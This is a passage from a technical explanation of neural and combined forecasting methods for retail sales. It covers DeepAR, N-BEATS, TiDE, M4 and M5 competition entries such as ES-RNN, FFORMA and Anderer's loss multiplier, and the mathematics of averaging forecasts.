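Here $y_{t-1}$ is the previous day's sales, and $x_t$ holds what is known in advance about day $t$, such as the weekday and the price. The function $f$ has the same weights for every product and every day, so DeepAR is a global model.

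The function consists of LSTM layers (long short-term memory, a common type of recurrent layer). Each layer keeps a set of stored values and updates them daily:

$$c_t = g_t\,c_{t-1} + i_t\,\tilde{c}_t$$

The new value $\tilde{c}_t$ comes from the day's inputs, and $g_t$ and $i_t$ are numbers between 0 and 1. Exponential smoothing has almost the same form, with $g_t$ fixed at $1-\alpha$ and $i_t$ fixed at $\alpha$. An LSTM recalculates both every day from its inputs, so it can give little weight to a burst of sales on a holiday and more weight to the same burst in an ordinary week.

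DeepAR then turns the hidden state into a probability distribution for that day's sales. For counts, Salinas and colleagues use the negative binomial distribution, which has a mean $\mu_t$ and a dispersion $\kappa_t$:

$$\mu_t = \log\!\left(1+e^{\,a\cdot h_t + b}\right), \qquad \kappa_t = \log\!\left(1+e^{\,a'\cdot h_t + b'}\right), \qquad \operatorname{Var}(y_t) = \mu_t + \kappa_t\,\mu_t^2$$

The logarithm keeps the mean and the dispersion positive. A product with mean daily sales of 1 and a dispersion of 1 sells nothing on half of all days. Under the simpler Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean, that share would be only 37%. Training adjusts all the weights to make the actual sales as probable as possible.

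To forecast beyond the last day of known sales, the network uses simulated sales as input. It draws a random number from its distribution for the first day, uses that number to produce a distribution for the second day, and repeats this through day 28. This gives one possible future for the product. Two hundred repetitions give two hundred possible futures, and the spread between them shows the uncertainty. Adding up the days in each one also gives a range for the 28-day total, which a store can use to decide how much to order.

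A network is hard to train on products that sell at very different rates, because the same weights must handle inputs of very different sizes. DeepAR divides each product's past sales by one plus their average, then scales the forecast back up. For a milk that sells 100 units a day and a toy that sells one unit every five days, the typical inputs become about 0.99 and 0.17. DeepAR also picks fast sellers more often during training, because they are few and the network would rarely train on them if every product had an equal chance.

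Salinas and colleagues report forecasts about 15% more accurate than earlier methods on several real data sets. They also stress that a shared network can forecast a product with little or no history, because it has learned from similar products.

### N-BEATS

N-BEATS, which Boris Oreshkin and colleagues published in 2019, has no recurrence. It is a stack of blocks, and each block is a small feed-forward network, meaning that numbers pass through its layers in one direction only. A block takes in a window of past sales and produces two outputs. One is a forecast, and the other is a "backcast", a reconstruction of the window it was given. The next block receives only the part of the window that the backcast failed to explain, and the final forecast is the sum of all the blocks' forecasts:

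$$x_{k+1} = x_k - \hat{x}_k, \qquad \hat{y} = \sum_k \hat{y}_k$$

Suppose a department sells 100 units on each weekday, 140 on Saturday and 130 on Sunday, an average of 110 a day. The first block might produce a flat backcast of 110 and forecast 110 for every future day. Subtracting the backcast leaves −10 for each weekday, +30 for Saturday and +20 for Sunday. If the second block reproduces this pattern and projects it forward, the two forecasts add up to 100, 140 and 130, and nothing remains for a third block to model.

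The standard version does not assign these roles to particular blocks, and training sets the weights of all the blocks together. Another version restricts some blocks to smooth curves and others to repeating waves, so a planner can look at the trend and the seasonal pattern separately.

N-BEATS resembles gradient boosting, except that it subtracts each block's output from the input rather than from the quantity to be predicted. In a test they ran after the M4 contest, Oreshkin and colleagues reported errors 3% lower than the winner's on the same data.

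The original N-BEATS design uses only past sales. This suits company or department totals, which have a steady trend and a strong weekly pattern, and the M5 runner-up used N-BEATS at those levels. It suits single products much less, because past sales don't reflect a price cut planned for next week.

### TiDE

Das, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Long-term Forecasting with TiDE*, keep the feed-forward approach and add information that the forecaster knows in advance. Their starting point was a finding that had embarrassed researchers in the field. Several elaborate forecasting networks based on the transformer, the design behind modern language models, had lost to a simple linear formula on standard tests. TiDE (time-series dense encoder) therefore has no recurrence and no transformer layers. It works in five steps:

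1. For each past and future day, a small block compresses the day's features into a few numbers. With 112 past days, 28 future days and 100 features a day, the network would otherwise have 14,000 inputs. Four numbers a day reduce this to 560.
2. An encoder takes in the past sales, the compressed features for all 140 days and fixed attributes such as the store. Several layers turn them into one list of numbers, the encoding.
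3. A decoder turns the encoding into a separate short list of numbers for each future day.
4. A last small block combines each day's list with that day's own compressed features and outputs the day's forecast.
5. A direct path adds a weighted sum of past sales to each forecast.

Das and colleagues illustrate the fourth step with Mother's Day, which strongly affects sales of certain gifts. The encoder already receives the holiday as an input, but the holiday's effect could be lost among hundreds of other inputs. The extra path lets each day's features directly influence that day's forecast. The fifth step makes the simple linear formula a special case of TiDE, so training can arrive at that formula if the data support nothing more complicated.

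TiDE forecasts all 28 days in one pass without using its own forecasts as inputs, so errors cannot build up from day to day as they can in DeepAR. It also uses the latest sales to forecast every day, unlike the simplest direct tree models.

According to Das and colleagues, TiDE matched or beat earlier networks on seven standard data sets and trained more than ten times as fast as the best transformer. The data sets cover electricity use, road traffic, weather and power equipment, but not shop sales, and the largest has 862 series. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well TiDE would forecast products that sell twice a week.

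### The third-place entry

Yunho Jeon and Sihyeon Seong, whom the University of Nicosia lists under the South Korean company MOFL, entered M5 as mf. Their 2022 paper, *Robust recurrent network model for intermittent time-series forecasting*, describes a DeepAR network with a changed training procedure.

In the usual training procedure, the network takes in the previous day's real sales at every step. Suppose a product sells 0, 0, 3, 0 and 0 units over five days. To predict the fourth day, the network always takes in the 3 during training, but when it forecasts it has only its own random draw for the third day, which might be 0 or 7. It therefore forecasts from histories unlike those it trained on, and the difference grows over the month. Jeon and Seong also gave the network its own draws during training, but still scored its output against the real sales.

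Salinas and colleagues had tried variants of this idea at Amazon. They saw no significant gain in accuracy, and training took longer to converge. The M5 result does not settle the disagreement, because Jeon and Seong's entry differed from standard DeepAR in several other ways.

They used the Tweedie loss, as the winner did, and gave the network about 100 features, covering past sales, the calendar, prices, promotions, events, product and store identifiers, and periods without sales. Makridakis and colleagues describe these features as similar to the winner's inputs. The best network entry in M5 therefore did not rely only on a network's ability, in principle, to form its own summaries from raw sales.

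Jeon and Seong trained 12 models, saving the weights at several points during training. Their final forecast was the plain average of 43 of these saved networks, all from late in training and chosen for their accuracy on past data. Twenty-four of them used dropout, which switches off a random part of the network at each training step so that the forecast cannot depend too heavily on any one part.

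Jeon and Seong chose the versions by average WRMSSE over all twelve levels on the last fourteen 28-day windows. These windows covered 392 days and so included every season. The winner's four windows covered less than four months, from February to May.

The table sets the entry's scores beside those of the winner, ES_bu and two small networks that the organisers ran as benchmarks.

| Method | Levels 1–9 (average) | Level 10 (product) | Level 11 (product and state) | Level 12 (product and store) | All levels |
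|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeon and Seong, 43 networks | 0.410 | 0.950 | 0.917 | 0.875 | 0.536 |
| Winner, 220 tree models | 0.385 | 0.966 | 0.929 | 0.884 | 0.520 |
| ES_bu | 0.573 | 1.012 | 0.969 | 0.915 | 0.671 |
| Small network, one for all series | 0.952 | 1.063 | 0.991 | 0.920 | 0.961 |
| Small networks, separate for each series | 0.965 | 1.084 | 1.014 | 0.943 | 0.977 |

Jeon and Seong had the best scores of the top 50 teams at levels 10 and 11. At level 12 they tied for the best, to three decimal places, with the team that finished sixth. The winner beat them at each of the first nine levels, which put them about 0.018 behind in the overall score. They made up only 0.003 of that at the other three.

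Jeon and Seong also came sixth in the rank test, which counts every series equally, so their networks did well on the sparsest series too. The level-12 score alone would not show this, because it weights products by dollar sales and a good score could come mostly from popular items.

Their lead over the winner at the three product levels was only 1.0% to 1.7%, measured over one month. It is still more believable than most gaps of that size in M5, because Hewamalage and colleagues found that rankings at level 12 were fairly stable.

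However, the lead may not come from neural networks. Jeon and Seong's networks were all recursive, while the winner averaged recursive and direct tree models. In tests on M5 data, recursive trees were up to 3.3% more accurate than direct ones at level 12, so recursion alone could explain a 1% lead.

### Two small networks that did badly

The organisers' networks had a single hidden layer of 28 units, took in 14 days of sales and predicted the next day. One benchmark trained ten such networks for each product in each store, about 305,000 in all, and used the median of their forecasts. The other trained networks on all the series together and added two inputs for how often a product sells and how much the amounts vary. Both did about as badly as Croston's method. A simple average of the two benchmarks' forecasts scored 0.953, slightly better than either alone.

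These results are weak evidence against deep learning. The networks' inputs did not include prices, holidays or weekday labels. The shared network trained on only three 14-day stretches per series, or about 91,000 examples, though the data contain roughly 500 times as many. Even so, it beat the separate networks at every level except 4, 5 and 6, which fits the general view that neural networks need to train on many series at once.

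A retailer who gives up on neural networks after a small one from a standard package does worse than exponential smoothing has repeated the organisers' result, but has learned almost nothing about what a network like Jeon and Seong's could do.

### Sensitivity to settings

Even a well-designed network can fail because of one setting. Januschowski and colleagues ran DeepAR on the M5 product-store series with the default settings of GluonTS, Amazon's free forecasting software. They then changed only the output distribution, from the Student-t, a symmetric bell curve with heavy tails, to the negative binomial. They also ran MQCNN, a network that slides small filters along the sales history and predicts quantiles directly, with its default settings.

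They scored each method by its quantile loss at level 12, for the nine quantiles of the uncertainty track.

| Quantile | DeepAR, Student-t | DeepAR, negative binomial | MQCNN | Winner of the uncertainty track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.165 | 0.319 | 0.319 | 0.320 | 0.312 |
| 0.5 | 0.766 | 0.705 | 0.712 | 0.698 |
| 0.835 | 0.754 | 0.600 | 0.609 | 0.585 |
| 0.975 | 0.430 | 0.202 | 0.213 | 0.182 |
| 0.995 | 0.310 | 0.074 | 0.084 | 0.055 |
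| Average of all nine | 0.440 | 0.347 | 0.351 | 0.336 |

This change alone cut the average loss by 21%. The two highest quantiles account for 56% of the improvement, and the four quantiles below the median for less than 4%. A symmetric distribution fits poorly when sales can never fall below zero but occasionally jump. Retailers use the upper quantiles to decide how much spare stock to hold.

With the right distribution, an otherwise untuned DeepAR came within about 3% of the uncertainty track's winner at this level. It did about as well as the team that finished fourth in the track, and better than those that finished second, third and fifth. However, the prizes depended on all twelve levels, and this test covered DeepAR at only one.

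Januschowski and colleagues use the result to explain why contestants avoided networks. A contestant who saw 0.440 for DeepAR and 0.351 for MQCNN would have had to decide which deserved weeks of work, and would probably have chosen wrongly. The test is less damaging to networks than it first appears, because DeepAR's poor score came from a default meant for other kinds of data. Salinas and colleagues had proposed the negative binomial for sales counts in 2017, so a contestant who had read their paper would have known to try it.

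Other evidence from the contest is harder to dismiss. Anderer, the runner-up, tried DeepAR at the bottom levels and found LightGBM consistently more accurate, according to Januschowski and colleagues, but Jeon and Seong scored better than the winner at the same levels. Both teams had the same data and started from the same published design, so the difference must lie in the inputs they used and how they trained and combined their networks.

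### A wider test in 2026

The networks in M5 date from 2020 or before, and newer designs have had time to improve on them. In *Intermittent time series forecasting*, Stefano Damato and three co-authors tested six kinds of network, LightGBM and five local methods on 42,174 series that contain zeros. The series come from five data sets:

- the 30,490 product-store series of M5
- daily sales of 1,191 items from an online shop
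- monthly vehicle sales, 3,000 series
- monthly sales of car parts, 2,493 series
- monthly demand for spare parts at the British Royal Air Force, 5,000 series

Every method produced a full distribution for each series. The researchers used RMSSE to score the mean and a scaled quantile loss to score five quantiles from 0.5 to 0.99, weighting every series in a data set equally. They trained each global model ten times from different random starting points, because a network's results can vary by chance between runs. They also tried each global model with three output distributions: the negative binomial, the Tweedie, and a "hurdle" version of the negative binomial, which sets the probability of a zero separately from the size of a sale.

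TiDE performed best overall. Large networks usually took longer to run and were less accurate. The slowest, a transformer called Autoformer, also gave results that varied a great deal from run to run. By contrast, Petropoulos and colleagues found that methods that needed more computation were slightly more accurate on monthly series.

The margins on M5 were small. The table shows each network's average loss minus TiDE's, so a positive number means the network did worse than TiDE. DLinear is the simple linear model that beat the transformers, and PatchTST is a newer transformer that splits the history into short segments.

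| Network | Negative binomial | Hurdle negative binomial | Tweedie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain feed-forward network | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| DLinear | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| DeepAR | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| PatchTST | −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

The best local method's scores on M5 average about 1.3, so a difference of 0.02 is less than 2%. With the negative binomial distribution, the four other networks did as well as TiDE or slightly better on M5. TiDE's advantage appeared mostly on other data. On the online shop's sales, with the same distribution, the other networks were worse than TiDE by 0.30 to 0.37, or about a tenth of a typical score there. On vehicle sales, DeepAR beat TiDE by 0.11.

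Some of DeepAR's disadvantage at the highest quantile may come from how it forecasts. It needs a separate pass through the network for every day of every sample path, so 200 paths for all the M5 series over 28 days require about 171 million daily steps. The researchers therefore stopped at 200 paths, which makes the 0.99 quantile depend on the two or three largest draws. TiDE needs one pass per series, after which extra draws take almost no compute, so they could take 10,000.

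On M5, TiDE beat all five local methods on every measure. The strongest of these was a model that Damato had published with two of the same co-authors in 2025. On a single laptop, it took roughly ten times as long to train and run as TiDE. The results were less clear on other datasets. For the Royal Air Force's spare parts, which few units request and which sometimes see sudden large orders, the best forecasts of the mean and of the 0.8 and 0.9 quantiles came from a method that uses no model, only how often each amount occurred in that item's past.

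LightGBM was slow to train, its results varied widely between runs, and it failed numerically on M5 with the Tweedie distribution. The researchers dropped it before the final comparisons. However, the conditions were unfavorable to tree-based models and differed in several ways from those in which such models had won M5.

Each input row for LightGBM held the recent sales history (112 days for M5), a series identifier and the dates, but no prices, events or rolling averages. A neural network loses less without rolling averages because a single unit can compute one by weighting 28 past days equally. A tree tests one column at a time, so it needs many splits on single noisy days to approximate the same average.

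LightGBM also received unscaled sales, while the networks received each product's history divided by the average size of its non-zero sales. The software for predicting distributions with trees could not do this scaling. Scaling each product separately helps trees because it lets the model apply a pattern learned from a fast seller to a slow one.

The researchers tried 100 combinations of settings for LightGBM and chose the best, while the networks ran on sensible defaults. This gave LightGBM an advantage, which makes the networks' accuracy more impressive. However, the search also accounts for much of LightGBM's training time, and a single run with fixed settings would have taken a small fraction as long.

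TiDE ran without prices, events or calendar features, so the parts of its design that handle them went unused. The study therefore compares methods that work mainly from past sales, at the level of single items. It supports a simple feed-forward network as a first choice for that task. Damato and his co-authors accept that trees make good point forecasts but object to the versions that predict a whole distribution.

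## The case for combining methods

In M5, neural networks forecast single products best and trees forecast stores and departments best, so a forecaster might reasonably want both. Supporters of combining argue more generally that several methods together are usually more accurate than the one a forecaster would have picked. Makridakis and colleagues call the value of combining the one finding that all five M competitions share.

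"Combining" covers three practices. A forecaster can average the forecasts of several models, as Im did with his six tree models. A forecaster can also build a statistical method and a neural network into one model and train them together, as the winner of M4 did. The third option is to use one model for total sales and another for single products and make their forecasts agree, as Anderer did in M5. Evidence that averaging works is little help in judging whether a hybrid of smoothing and neural networks works, because averaging gains from errors that cancel, while the hybrid gains from having its parts do different tasks.

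### What an average guarantees

Take $n$ forecasts $f_1,\dots,f_n$ of the same sales figure $y$, and write $\bar f$ for their average. Expanding the squares gives

$$(\bar f-y)^2=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (f_i-y)^2-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (f_i-\bar f)^2$$

The squared error of an average forecast equals the mean squared error of the individual forecasts minus their variance. If sales are 10 and two models forecast 8 and 14, their squared errors are 4 and 16, with a mean of 10. The average forecast is 11 and the variance is 9, so the average forecast's squared error is 10 − 9 = 1.

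The squared error of an averaged forecast equals the average of its members' squared errors minus the variance of their forecasts. The variance is never negative, so the averaged forecast can't have a larger squared error than its members have on average. The same holds for the RMSSE of each series, and therefore for the WRMSSE. An average of two entries scores no worse than the midpoint of their two scores, whatever the data.

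Combining methods matters most to a forecaster who can't tell which model is better. Ma and Fildes trained two tree models, one recursive and one direct. A team that chose between them by validation score would have entered the recursive model, which scored 0.660 in the test window, worse than the direct model's 0.510. Averaging the two would have scored 0.585 at worst, about 13% better than ES_bu.

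The formula does not guarantee that the average forecast will beat the best model's forecast. If sales are 10 and the models forecast 11 and 17, the average is 14, which is much worse than 11.

How much an average gains depends on how alike the errors are. If $n$ equally accurate models have errors with variance $\sigma^2$, and every pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, the error of the average has variance

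$$\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.9, which is plausible for copies of one model trained from different random starts, averaging six models cuts the typical error by 4.3% and averaging 43 cuts it by 5.0%. Averaging just two equally good models whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 cuts it by 13%. Mixing different kinds of model should therefore help more than averaging copies of one, provided that the models are about equally accurate.

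### The hybrid that won M4

Entrants in the M4 competition forecast 100,000 series, from yearly to hourly, using only each series' past values, with no prices, events or dates. Slawek Smyl, a data scientist at Uber, won with ES-RNN, a single model that combines exponential smoothing and a recurrent neural network.

Smyl had reasons not to rely on a network alone. In earlier tests on the M3 data, his networks had been less accurate than his own extensions of exponential smoothing in every category. *M4 Forecasting Competition* (Smyl, Ranganathan and Pasqua, 2018), Uber's account of the contest, reports that networks trained on many series tend to average their responses too much, so the forecasts do not fit each series closely enough. Seasonality was a particular problem because a network cannot identify the December values without dates, and the series came from many sources with different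 seasonal patterns.

Smyl (2020), in *A hybrid method of exponential smoothing and recurrent neural networks for time series forecasting*, gives the formulas. For a monthly series, two smoothing equations track a level $\ell_t$ and a seasonal factor $s_t$ for each month of the year:

$$\ell_t=\alpha\,\frac{y_t}{s_t}+(1-\alpha)\,\ell_{t-1},\qquad s_{t+12}=\beta\,\frac{y_t}{\ell_t}+(1-\beta)\,s_t$$

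The model then divides each recent value by the latest level and by its own month's factor, takes the logarithm, and passes the result to the network. The network outputs one number $z_h$ for each future month $h$, and the model reverses the scaling:

$$\hat y_{t+h}=e^{z_h}\;\ell_t\;s_{t+h}$$

Suppose the level is 200 and the seasonal factor for December is 1.5. Smoothing without a trend would forecast 300 for next December. If the network outputs 0.05, the forecast becomes $e^{0.05}\times 300$, or about 315. The level and seasonal factor still come from smoothing, but the trend comes from the network and no longer has to be a straight line.

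Smyl's method is a hybrid, rather than two methods run one after the other, because its parts are trained together. Each series has its own $\alpha$, $\beta$ and starting seasonal factors, while all the series share the network's weights, and each optimisation step adjusts all of these to reduce the forecast error. The smoothing parameters are therefore fitted to make the network's forecasts as accurate as possible, whereas a separate procedure that removes the seasonality first produces estimates that meet some statistical criterion.

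Smyl also added a penalty for a jagged level. It squares the differences between successive month-to-month changes in the logarithm of the level, so steady growth incurs no penalty and zigzags incur a large one. With a smooth level, the network mostly fit the trend instead of leftover seasonal noise. Smyl thinks he might not have won without the penalty.

He also found that the model's forecasts were too high, probably because it was trained on a logarithmic scale while the competition measured errors in the original units. He corrected this by training on the quantile loss with a probability slightly below 0.5, typically 0.45 to 0.49, which penalises overestimates slightly more than underestimates.

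Finally, he averaged the forecasts from the last four or five passes through the data, from several models trained on different subsets of the series, and from six to nine complete training runs. More runs brought no improvement, as one would expect from the variance formula when models are so similar. For some kinds of series he used what he calls an ensemble of specialists. It starts by training several models on random subsets, then repeatedly finds the best few models for each series and retrains each model on the series it forecasts well. In his earlier work this had improved accuracy by about 3% on monthly M3 data, but the gain was not stable.

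*The M4 Competition* (2018) reports that the hybrid's average percentage error was close to 10% lower than the contest benchmark's. The six entries that used only machine learning all did worse than the benchmark, and only one of them beat a naive forecast adjusted for seasonality. Of the 17 most accurate entries, 12 were combinations of mostly statistical methods.

The benchmark was undemanding. According to *Evaluating State of the Art, Forecasting Ensembles- and Meta-learning Strategies for Model Fusion* (2022), it was the plain average of three versions of exponential smoothing. Makridakis and colleagues later noted that a median of four statistical methods had been about as accurate as the two best M4 entries. N-BEATS, which has no smoothing equations, also beat the hybrid, though only in a test after the contest.

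Smyl's hybrid still performs well. *Echo State Networks for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) compares statistical methods and several kinds of recurrent network on M4 data, and Smyl's original forecasts have the lowest error on every measure. Their combined error score is 0.858, compared with 1 for the seasonally adjusted naive forecast.

### Learned weights in second place

The M4 runner-up was a more conventional combination, except that its weights depended on the series. Pablo Montero-Manso and three colleagues fitted nine standard methods to every series, including ARIMA, exponential smoothing, two naive forecasts and one small neural network, and averaged the forecasts using those weights. They later published the method in *FFORMA* (Montero-Manso et al., 2020).

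Montero-Manso (2018), in *Methodology*, describes the steps. The team first hid the end of each series, fitted the nine methods to the rest and recorded each method's error on the hidden part. It then described each series with 42 numbers, such as its length and the strength of its trend and seasonality. Gradient boosted trees took in those 42 numbers and put out nine scores $a_1,\dots,a_9$, one per method, which the team converted into weights that are positive and sum to 1:

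$$w_i=\frac{e^{a_i}}{\sum_j e^{a_j}},\qquad \text{training loss}=\sum_i w_i E_i$$

Here $E_i$ is the error of method $i$ on that series. If three methods have scores of 1, 0 and 0, their weights are 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21. If they forecast 100, 110 and 120, the combined forecast is about 106.

The trees in this method learn which forecasting methods tend to do well on which kinds of series, for example that a seasonal method should get more weight when past seasonality is strong. The forecasts themselves come from those methods, not from the trees.

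The loss also adds up the errors of the separate methods, which is a limitation because it gives no credit for two methods whose errors cancel. If the errors on a series were known in advance, putting all the weight on the single best method would minimize the loss. The combining method mixes forecasts because it can't identify the best one with certainty from 42 numbers. Montero-Manso considers it an advantage that the weights must be positive and sum to 1, because this makes overfitting less likely than with unrestricted weights.

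### No M5 winner used the M4 recipe

None of the five M5 winners combined a classical statistical forecaster with deep learning. Im averaged tree models, and Jeon and Seong averaged neural networks. Miyahara and Lahoud used one tree model for each forecast. Anderer used trees and a neural network, but no statistical method. Makridakis and colleagues describe M5 as the first M competition in which all the top methods were "pure" machine learning.

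Among the 17 teams in the top 50 whose methods are known, two came closest to the M4 recipe:

- The team in 16th place, N60610, forecast each product-store series with either LightGBM or a Kalman filter, whichever suited that series better. A Kalman filter is a statistical method that keeps a running estimate of a hidden quantity, such as the current level of demand, and corrects it after each observation. This is a choice between two methods for each series, and the team did not average them.
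- The team in 17th place, MonashSL_STU, took the plain average of LightGBM and a pooled regression, which is a single linear regression fitted to all the series together.

Both scored 0.552, about 6% worse than Im and 18% better than ES_bu. Neither used deep learning. The team in 21st place combined LightGBM with neural networks and scored 0.557, and the team in 36th place mixed classical statistical modelling with two kinds of boosted trees and scored 0.568. The gold-medal entry described in *Blending gradient boosted trees and neural networks for point and probabilistic forecasting* also combined trees with networks.

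The absence of smoothing hybrids near the top doesn't show that they would have failed, because the methods of 33 of the top 50 teams are unknown and none of the other 17 reported trying one. But the M5 data removed much of the reason for Smyl's design. M5 teams had dates, so a network or a tree could learn the weekly pattern from a weekday column without smoothing equations. They also had prices and events, which the M4 formulas don't include.

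The product-store series also contain too many zeros for those formulas. Smyl chose seasonal factors that multiply the level because every M4 value was positive, and his model takes the logarithm of each scaled value, which is undefined for a day without sales, so an M5 team would have had to rewrite both parts. Smyl and his colleagues at Uber still considered sparse series a natural fit for a hybrid, because a shared network can learn from busier series. The M4 model might also have struggled with M5 because all of its data were daily. Smyl reports that the model did poorly on daily and weekly data, and that he brought it up to the level of the best benchmarks only after the contest, by letting the smoothing parameters change three times as fast during training.

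### How the runner-up made two levels agree

Anderer's entry shows another way to use two kinds of model. In *Hierarchical forecasting with a top-down alignment of independent level forecasts*, Anderer and Li (2021) explain that the method puts the accuracy of the company total first and deliberately accepts somewhat worse product forecasts. They made this choice because each of the twelve levels counts equally, however few series it contains, and the upper levels are easier to forecast.

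For the total, Anderer used N-BEATS, a network of stacked blocks that needs only past sales. He trained it on the 24 series of levels 1 to 5 and averaged the forecasts from versions that used the previous 84, 140 and 196 days of sales. He stopped training after 10 passes through the data because the network began to overfit after about 12. He used only the forecast of the company total in the next step and kept the forecasts for states, stores, categories and departments as a check.

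Anderer trained one LightGBM model per store to forecast product sales. The inputs were the product, its price and price changes, the calendar, events, SNAP days and the week when the product first went on sale. Unusually, they included no past sales. Anderer and Li argue that prices, the time of year and events can influence slow sellers more than recent sales history does, and they found the results more stable without it. The model's errors don't feed into its later forecasts, as they do in a recursive model. But it can't respond to a rise in sales over the last few weeks, and trees can't continue a rise beyond the range of the training data. The forecasts may look sensible for each product and still add up to the wrong total.

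Anderer corrected the total by changing the training loss. He used squared error but multiplied it by a number $m$ whenever sales were higher than the forecast. With $m$ below 1, the penalty is smaller for forecasting too low than for forecasting too high, so the model learns to forecast lower.

Take a product that sells 0, 0, 0 and 4 units on four days, and look for the best constant forecast $f$ between 0 and 4. The forecast is too high on three days and too low on one, so the loss is

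$$L(f)=3f^2+m\,(4-f)^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$6f-2m\,(4-f)=0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad f=\frac{4m}{3+m}$$

With $m=1$ this is the mean, 1. With $m=0.95$ it is 3.8/3.95, or about 0.96.

To choose $m$, Anderer searched by hand through values up to 2 for the one that made the product forecasts add up most nearly to the network's forecast of the total:

$$\min_m\ \sqrt{\frac{1}{28}\sum_{t=1}^{28}\left(T_t-\sum_{i}\hat y_{i,t}(m)\right)^2}$$

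Here $T_t$ is the N-BEATS forecast of company sales on day $t$, and $\hat y_{i,t}(m)$ is the LightGBM forecast for product-store series $i$, trained with multiplier $m$. The search uses no sales from the month being forecast, so Anderer could run it before the test window began. The search gave a multiplier of 0.95. He then trained five models for each of the ten stores, with multipliers of 0.90, 0.93, 0.95, 0.97 and 0.99, and averaged the five forecasts for each series.

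In Anderer's method, the multiplier changes what the trees learn. But in the organisers' summary, Makridakis and colleagues describe the entry as tree forecasts "externally adjusted through multipliers", and count it as evidence for adjusting forecasts after a model has produced them.

Multiplying finished forecasts by 0.96 lowers every product's forecast by 4%. A multiplier of 0.95 in the loss lowers the forecast by about 4% for a product that sells 0, 0, 0 and 4, but by only 0.6% for one that sells 3, 5, 3 and 5, because the second product's forecast was already close to its sales. The loss multiplier therefore mainly lowers forecasts for products with irregular sales. Lahoud's entry did rescale finished forecasts, so the organisers' description fits his method.

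Describing the method as "trees plus deep learning" also overstates the network's contribution to the final forecast. Anderer used the 28 daily totals from N-BEATS only to choose $m$. The weekly pattern, the effect of prices and the split between products all come from LightGBM. Any other method that forecast the month's overall level well would have served the same purpose.

That choice of level still had a large effect on the upper levels, where Anderer's entry did best. It also made his result depend partly on luck. After the contest, Anderer and Li used the actual sales to find the best multiplier for the validation window, which was 1.16, with a WRMSSE of 0.529. In the next 28 days, the entry built around 0.95 scored 0.528. The same trees' forecasts therefore had to be raised in one month and lowered slightly in the next. For the product that sells 0, 0, 0 and 4, a multiplier of 1.16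 gives a forecast of 1.12, about 16% higher than the forecast with 0.95.

A team that tuned $m$ on the latest known sales, as most teams tuned their settings, would probably have used 1.16 and forecast far too high. This counts in favour of Anderer's rule, which adjusts $m$ to the month ahead. But the rule depends on an accurate forecast of the total. If N-BEATS had been several percent too high in June 2016, the search would have picked a larger $m$ and spread the error across every product. Anderer and Li do not say what value the rule would have chosen for the validation window, so we cannot tell whether it works in general or only worked once. The top teams' level 1 rankings in the first and second halves of the test month had a very low correlation, which is a reason to doubt that the rule works in general.

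More formal methods of making forecasts agree across levels were hard to use in M5. The best-known, minimum trace reconciliation, combines separate forecasts for every level, weighting them by how their errors vary together. For 42,840 series, the covariance matrix of those errors has about 1.8 billion entries. Makridakis and colleagues report that many teams tried standard reconciliation methods without success, and suggest the size of the data, the overlapping hierarchies and the need to avoid negative forecasts as likely causes. Anderer's rule needs one extra model and a search over a single parameter.

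### Whether the benchmark averages beat their members

The organisers base their case for combining partly on two of their own benchmarks, an average of exponential smoothing and ARIMA and an average of top-down and bottom-up forecasts. On the contest's main measure, neither average was more accurate than both of the forecasts it combined, although the organisers write that each was.

| Average of | Members, all levels | Average, all levels | Members, level 12 | Average, level 12 |
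|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential smoothing and ARIMA, bottom-up | 0.671 and 0.908 | 0.723 | 0.915 and 0.917 | 0.907 |
| Exponential smoothing and ARIMA, top-down | 0.720 and 0.796 | 0.745 | 0.915 and 0.910 | 0.912 |
| Exponential smoothing, top-down and bottom-up | 0.720 and 0.671 | 0.682 | 0.915 and 0.915 | 0.905 |
| Small neural networks, separate and shared | 0.977 and 0.961 | 0.953 | 0.943 and 0.920 | 0.921 |

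Three of the four averaged forecasts have a WRMSSE between those of their members. Each beats the midpoint of its members' scores, but mathematically an average can't do worse than that midpoint. Only the average of the two small networks beats both its members, and it is still far worse than ES_bu.

The company total shows why averaging ES_bu with ARIMA did harm. Let $\sigma_1$ be the typical error of the better method, $\sigma_2$ that of the worse one, $r$ their ratio $\sigma_2/\sigma_1$ and $\rho$ the correlation between their errors. The plain average beats the better method only if

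$$\frac{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2+2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2}{4}<\sigma_1^2 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad r^2+2\rho r<3$$

At level 1, ES_bu scored 0.426 and bottom-up ARIMA 0.829, so $r$ is 1.95 and the average could beat ES_bu only if the correlation between their errors was below about −0.2. The average scored 0.522, which implies a correlation of about 0.31. A correlation this low would have helped a great deal if the two methods had been equally good. Even the best possible weights, about 89% on exponential smoothing and 11% on ARIMA, would have lowered the error only from 0.426 to 0.417, and nobody could have known those weights beforehand.

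At level 12 the two members are nearly equal in accuracy. When $r$ is 1, the condition holds for any correlation below 1, so averaging two equally accurate forecasts improves accuracy unless they are perfectly correlated. The average of top-down and bottom-up exponential smoothing scored 0.905, the best of all 24 benchmarks at this level. It also beat the entry by Anderer, who finished second among 5,507 teams, at each of the three product levels (1.008 against 1.023 at level 10, 0.960 against 0.964 at level 11, and 0.905 against 0.907 at level 12), although neither of its members uses prices or events. The whole numbers in Anderer's file may account for some of the difference at level 12.

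The organisers' rank test, which counts every series equally, is consistent with the level-12 results. Each of the four averages has a better mean rank than either of the methods it combines, and the first and third in the table rank first and second among the 24 benchmarks. Combining therefore helped for the typical product but not for the totals, where one of the two methods was usually much worse than the other.

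### An average of five leading entries

Makridakis and colleagues also averaged five contest entries, taking the best one at each level. These came from Anderer, Im, the team of Jeon and Seong, wyzJack_STU, and Daniela A, whose entry was best for the company total. The plain average scored 0.510, compared with 0.520 for Im alone.

The average was more accurate than Im's entry at all twelve levels, by 8.9% at level 1 and by 0.1% to 8.5% at the others. At levels 2, 3, 6, 7, 8 and 9, it was more accurate than any single entry in the top 50. It needed no reconciliation, because an average of coherent forecasts is also coherent. Its score was still within 0.002 of the score from picking the best entry separately at each level.

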